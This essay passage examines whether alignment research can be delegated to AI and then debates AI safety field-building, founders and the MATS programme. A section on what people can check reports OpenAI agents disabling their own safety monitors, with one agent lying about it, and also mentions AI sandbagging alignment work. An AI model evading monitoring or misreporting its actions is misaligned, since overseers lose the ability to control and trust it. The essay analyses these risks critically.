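One commenter pointed out that people who understand alignment too poorly to supervise an AI working on it presumably also understand it too poorly to solve it alone, so Wentworth's argument gives them no reason to do the work themselves rather than delegate it. His advice still holds, since learning more would help with either plan, but the objection weakens his case against delegating.

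A reviewer of the 2023 essay thought it also neglected the main hope of people who want to delegate, which is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argued, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince the people who mattered, because a wrong solution would be just as persuasive. The reviewer still worried that an AI might learn to explain itself well in training but fail to do so on alignment research, where humans can't reliably test it, and that a reckless company might ask its AI about safety and then follow the reckless plan it suggested.

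### What people can check

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that one agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. The other removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, but the agents might have been overzealous in following instructions or might have had a tendency to evade monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the company didn't consider these incidents its most severe.

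This is close to what Wentworth warned about, since people gave ordinary instructions and got something they would never have asked for. His claim that instincts about employees won't carry over "at all" still looks too strong, because human employees also silence annoying alarms and lie about it. But a manager who catches an employee doing this can usually form a fair idea of why, and OpenAI couldn't do so with its agents. It still found out what they had done and published both cases within three weeks, so its power over them was real, though incomplete.

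Monitoring only helps if someone acts on the alerts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Delegation has worked much better in mathematics. In 2026 AI proved major results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and computers can check some of the proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, so the AI's motives don't matter. Someone who couldn't find a proof themselves can still ask for one, but they need to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. That usually takes much less skill than finding the proof. So a person with modest wizard power can have a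 great deal of real king power over an AI mathematician. A pass-or-fail test made Heumann's decompiling agents useful for much the same reason.

Some alignment research can also be tested fairly well. If an AI proposes a better way to detect sabotage, people can plant sabotage and count how much of it the method finds. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is reasonably optimistic about work that people can evaluate as they evaluate other sciences. Companies want to automate those sciences too, so they have a commercial reason to solve the evaluation problems. This optimism assumes that AI systems won't deliberately do worse work on alignment than on other subjects. The essay also warns that automation of the other sciences may come too late, when AI is already improving so fast that little time remains for alignment.

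The essay presents a less hopeful view of conceptual research, the part of alignment that resembles philosophy or futurism. It defines such research by how people can evaluate it, not by the skills used to produce it. An example might be an argument that an AI will keep accepting correction after it becomes far more intelligent than the people correcting it. Nobody can safely test this by experiment, and humans don't have a good record of settling such questions by argument alone.

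So the main crux does seem to be how well people can check the work, which varies a great deal within alignment research. The ability to check also affects how much a more capable AI would help. Leading AI developers have proposed automating alignment research, and some researchers and forecasters expect most of the work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the assumption that the research will speed up along with AI capabilities, and points to structural barriers. If one of those barriers is the time people need to check results, a more capable AI will mainly add to the results waiting to be checked.

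Wentworth doesn't rule out delegation. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he writes that if there is little time left, "we need to outsource some stuff to AI". He expects human understanding to remain the main bottleneck even then, because someone has to tell real progress from slop that only looks like progress. He therefore plans to keep working on foundations until very late. At least one supporter of automation had similarly argued, in response to the 2023 essay, that people should do alignment research directly now, partly to be better placed to automate it later.

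The foundational work could make more of the research checkable. Wentworth wants to learn how minds summarize the world, use this to find the concepts inside an AI, and then direct the AI's search for plans at a goal chosen from those concepts. A box of gas has a simple summary of this kind. Its molecules collide chaotically, so after a short time the only facts useful for predicting the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. If many other concepts are natural in this sense, people might be able to recognize them inside a neural network and then check claims about an AI's goals that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

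Wentworth also has to check his own work, and doing the research himself doesn't make that easy. A commenter on the 2025 update called his theory overly simplistic and "probably basically useless", though the commenter hadn't followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024. Wentworth tests the mathematics on ordinary physical systems, which can show that it describes a gas. To apply it to an AI, he would need to understand how a neural network represents the world, and he says he understands much less about that.

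## Careers in AI safety: researchers, founders and field-builders

To grow beyond a handful of researchers, a field needs people to recruit, train, fund and organize them. People in AI safety call this work field-building. Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers under mentors, thinks it gets too little respect. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he writes that rationalists, roughly the community around LessWrong, prize wizard power, such as original research, over king power, such as "raising and marshaling armies of researchers" to solve alignment.

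Kidd warns that he has a conflict of interest because he is a founder and field-builder, and that his claims have "less substantiation than I'd like". He wrote the post with ChatGPT. Most of his proposals, such as more podcast interviews with founders and grant rounds for new organizations, would help people in his position.

### Which way do the incentives point?

Wentworth's first premise was that social incentives push people towards king power. Kidd thinks they do the opposite in AI safety, where researchers tend to get more status, more pay and better access to offices and advisers. He traces this partly to the field's origins in movements founded by academics and individual tech workers. He also thinks the sceptical, cautious people who worry most about AI are rarely the type to launch companies.

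Wentworth's account, like Kidd's, applies to AI safety, since he works in the field and felt pulled towards managing more people. Perhaps the two are describing different stages of a career. A newcomer gains most from doing good research, and once the research succeeds, people start urging them to hire a team.

Pay figures offer some support for Kidd's view. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he estimated that a junior engineer at a leading AI company might earn around $350,000. He put pay for research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, at $100,000 to $170,000, and said MATS paid far less than the top rates. But these differences are mostly between companies and nonprofits. A better test would compare the pay of researchers and managers at the same organization.

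The evidence on status is mixed. One commenter, an executive at Redwood Research, admitted to being more motivated to do novel intellectual work than is best for Redwood, and thought MATS's lack of prestige made it harder for Kidd to hire. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, thought founding an organization was already "pretty high status", at least once it seems to have momentum. The answer also depends on which founders are meant. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, asked whether the central examples were the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI, who lack neither money nor status. Kidd meant the founders of organizations like Redwood and MATS.

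Kidd says that Catalyze Impact, which helps people start safety organizations, gets "tons of applications from researchers", which is more interest than one would expect if low status were keeping founders away. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, though he did little to encourage them beyond a short talk in each programme. This evidence leaves out anyone who gave up on the field earlier, and another field-builder in the thread knew quite a few competent builders who had. MATS has since opened a track for founders, and could get better evidence than anything in the thread by comparing the number and quality of applicants per place with those for its research tracks.

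### How fast the field is growing

Kidd's main argument for more founders is that applications to MATS were growing faster than the field itself. Mentor applications were growing 2.2 times a year and fellow applications 1.8 times, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25 times. He wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At the current rate, it would grow about sixfold. A tenfold increase would require growth of about 1.33 times a year, which is fairly close to the current trend, but a hundredfold increase would require about 1.78 times, which is extremely ambitious.

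Two months later, Kidd gave lower figures for annual growth in applications, 1.4 to 1.7 times for the programme and about 1.5 times for mentors. He cited Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) for the field's growth rate. It estimates that technical AI safety grew from the equivalent of 300 full-time workers in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or about 26% a year. It also estimates that non-technical work grew from 100 to 500. Together they grew from 400 to 1,100, or about 40% a year, and at that rate the field would be roughly 15 times larger in eight years. Some of that rise may come from better data. Still, if Kidd counts governance, which he lists among the areas that can absorb more people, the field may already be growing fast enough for his lower target.

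The mismatch also doesn't show that the field lacks founders. In the interview, Kidd said hiring managers had money and a clear need for staff but couldn't find people good enough. Fast-growing teams want recruits who can soon manage others, and he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. He guessed the gap came from employers' high standards and "maybe a deficit of founders as well". So the field seems short of king power, but much of the shortage is of managers, who can work at existing organizations.

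### Would more founders help?

Habryka wants more people to start organizations but found Kidd's arguments "quite weak". If the goal is only to make the field bigger, he wrote, people could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can absorb a great deal of talent. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more by starting a new research organization or training programme. But Kidd later said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and FAR.AI doubling, which supports Habryka's point. Habryka wasn't recommending this route, though, because he thought sending people to many of these organizations would have quite bad consequences. He therefore doubts that growth is the right measure at all.

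Nanda objected on grounds of experience, because founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, often with no mentor to defer to and no clear sign when they get it wrong. He struggled to think of a successful safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone suggested Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, as an example. Kidd pointed to its chief operating officer, who joined shortly after it began, but another commenter could find no AI safety experience on the officer's LinkedIn page.

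Kidd accepted that strong researchers should found research organizations. He thought people could learn field-building, advocacy and product development on the job, and reminded Nanda that Nanda himself had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. That is a good reply about mentoring, but Nanda already knew a lot about the research he would supervise. Both like the idea of pairing a researcher with someone who can run an organization, which seems to resolve most of their disagreement.

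Other critics worried about what recruits end up doing. A commenter, Jeremy, argued that people slip from the right problem to an easier, useless one, and that MATS had done this by dropping mentors who worked on the real problems. This resembles Wentworth's complaint that people in groups pass the hard tasks to one another. Kidd said the case involved two mentors and that a committee of experts had advised on the decision. Jeremy later regretted singling out MATS, which he called the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered, but he still thought its leaders shouldn't defer to a committee on which research matters.

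Recruits can also do the opposite of what the recruiter hoped. Between 2018 and 2020, one commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, recruit at its AIRCS workshops. Their most obvious success was a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but reported by the end that they had decided to work on it. A few months later, this person quit a job outside machine learning to work at OpenAI on making AI more powerful. The commenter called this "paradoxical impact", but guessed that the workshops did more good than harm overall.

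One striking case can't show how often this happens. Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies and that 22% do safety work at for-profit companies. Whether the second figure is reassuring depends on what one thinks of those companies. The categories also overlap. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one of the three alumni who said they worked on capabilities described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

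An ordinary startup learns from its customers whether its product is useful. One commenter pointed out that a safety nonprofit gets most of its feedback from funders, AI companies and Bay Area ideas of prestige, which the companies heavily influence. The largest funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had a worldview close to Anthropic's, in the commenter's opinion. An ambitious founder would then tend to build whatever these groups already liked. Kidd answered that MATS chooses some mentors for diversity, puts people who disagree on its selection committee and requires everyone to declare conflicts of interest. These precautions are sensible at MATS, but they don't give a new founder with a single funder another source of feedback.

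Another commenter, Cleo, thought that safety founders should be cautious because they could do harm. An investor can lose only the money put into a startup, so a few big successes can pay for many failures. But a safety organization can do as much harm as the good it hopes to do, so a portfolio of risky projects might not do more good than harm. Kidd thought serious harm was unlikely, except from a new frontier AI company or a "toxic advocacy org". The first exception is important because the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic said that safety was among their reasons for starting.

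One commenter agreed with Kidd that the field undervalues building things, but thought he was encouraging the wrong things. The commenter argued that the reason to found an organization is to work on a problem everyone else is neglecting, so there is little point in starting "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab" (evals test what AI models can do, and interp is interpretability). The commenter added that founders can't find a neglected problem by asking around, because if people could see it, someone would probably be working on it. Kidd replied that three or four decent-sized evals organizations aren't many for all the models and risks that need testing, and that many founders and funders have a list of things they want someone to build.

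Kidd is probably right that a second good team can be useful, but his lists can only contain problems that somebody has already noticed. To find problems nobody has noticed, a founder needs to understand the subject better than the people giving advice, which takes wizard power.

### Has MATS become better or worse at choosing people?

Kidd said he didn't really understand the worry that growth would dilute the field, because grantmakers and selective programmes could keep their standards high. Habryka answered that some of the people they turn away learn to look like what the selectors want, which makes every sign of talent less reliable. Kidd said that he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants and that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished, because he thought it was "very very obvious" that the typical participant had been getting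 worse. He claimed that by the end of a programme half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival.

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round of open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Kidd gave these figures alongside rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding test scores, though he said the acceptance rate alone wasn't meant to settle the matter. Habryka replied that his theory predicted a falling rate, since more people were competing to get in.

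The number is consistent with both views. If MATS could perfectly measure what it wanted, extra applicants could only help, since it could still choose everyone it would have chosen before. But if its tests don't measure an important quality, applicants who test well can displace applicants who have that quality.

Kidd largely accepted Habryka's explanation that mentor ratings were rising because more mentors now care mainly about skill at carrying out research, usually in machine learning. He called this "a feature, not a bug". *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of an unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's selection process, gives the formula used to score applicants to that summer's empirical research track: 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. Understanding of AI risk had no score of its own, though mentors ranked the applicants who got through. So MATS may well have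 become better at finding skilled researchers and worse at finding people who think hard about what to research.

Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The fourth had more people who impressed them, but also more very incompetent people. They had met a few participants in the eighth who had hardly thought about the danger from AI, but most were very concerned about it, contrary to Habryka's claim. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, from the same 2026 analysis, warns that nobody can observe quality directly and that MATS measured proxies for it differently from one programme to the next. The coding scores and job placements can't settle Kidd and Habryka's disagreement, because Habryka doesn't much value what they measure.

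### The reluctant founder

The commenter who worried about funders and prestige described two types of founder. One wants to marshal an army to solve alignment. The other is a researcher who sees work that needs doing and builds a team because they can't do it all alone. The commenter called the second type "reluctant founders" and was most optimistic about people roughly 70% of the way towards the research end.

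A reluctant founder uses both kinds of power Wentworth describes. They use their own understanding to choose the problem and judge the results, and rely on other people for most of the work. This answers much of his worry about king power, or power over people, because the founder has chosen the direction and can tell when it goes wrong. The role also fits some of the approaches he favours, such as whole brain emulation.

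Kidd's research suggests that such people are fairly common at the top of the field. MATS interviewed 31 research leads and hiring managers and sorted technical researchers into three types. "Connectors" turn theoretical arguments into new lines of experiment, "iterators" develop those lines, and "amplifiers" help larger teams work well. Kidd said in January that almost nobody hires connectors, because the good ones are usually running an organization already. In his 2025 post he complained that many successful founders work in research-heavy roles, which he took as a sign of misplaced status. The reason could equally be that research skill helps people found good safety organizations. We can't tell which explanation is right from a list of successes, because it leaves out the researchers whose organizations failed.

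The commenter doubted that Kidd's proposals would attract reluctant founders. Someone who builds a team because their research requires one probably doesn't need a podcast to make founding look glamorous. Practical help might attract more of them. According to *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations*, a 2026 post by someone with 12 years of experience running young nonprofits in other fields, the researcher in charge often spends the first year struggling with operations at the expense of research that only they can do. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) announced a web page, made largely at Kidd's suggestion, that lists incubators, investors and fiscal sponsors. A reluctant founder could immediately use a fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that handles a new project's money and legal status.

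Kidd trained as a quantum physicist but, according to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, decided he would have more impact building infrastructure than publishing papers. MATS has since grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows. Habryka thinks MATS's biggest problem is that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher or even attempts the work they are trying to cultivate, which makes the programme harder to steer.

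### Career advice in 2026

MATS acted on Kidd's argument in autumn 2026 by opening a track for founders and field-builders. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. One of the track's mentors doesn't require research experience, but asks for a strong motivation to reduce the risk from misaligned superintelligence, plus either an impressive career elsewhere, such as five years at a top consultancy with unusually fast promotion, or a record of running AI safety programmes. MATS is also funding wizards, through a residency launched in August that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months.

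Kidd expects AI to increase the demand for managers. Employers still want iterators most, but coding agents are taking over some of the work iterators do. In January, he predicted that amplifiers would be in greater demand than iterators within a year or two. He advised iterators to learn to manage both people and AI systems.

In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that Google DeepMind's safety team prefers producing knowledge to advocacy. A reader asked how the team distinguished the two. In August, someone apparently on the team replied with a link to Wentworth's *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* and wrote that the team "tends to seek wizard power rather than king power". Their example was deciding how much time to spend networking and building influence to get safety measures into Google's products.

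That seems a fair use of the distinction, though someone still has to exercise the king power. The same announcement advertises the support of Google's leadership and the influence of Google's decisions on policymakers. People who join the team can concentrate on research partly because others built and run the company.

MATS reported in August 2026 that it had 631 alumni, that 75% of those who finished before 2026 worked in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded safety startups that were still active. It had earlier announced that about 80% of 446 fellows worked in safety and around 10% were founders. The drop to 75% might be real or might come from a change in who was counted. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have worked in safety without the programme. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes including MATS, argues that the field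 funds training on this scale without knowing whether it works, and could find out cheaply.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports on an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, in which 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with useful connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. People with good outcomes were probably more likely to reply. But the answers suggest that even a programme for training researchers gives them much besides wizard power, since a reference helps only if an employer trusts the mentor who wrote it.
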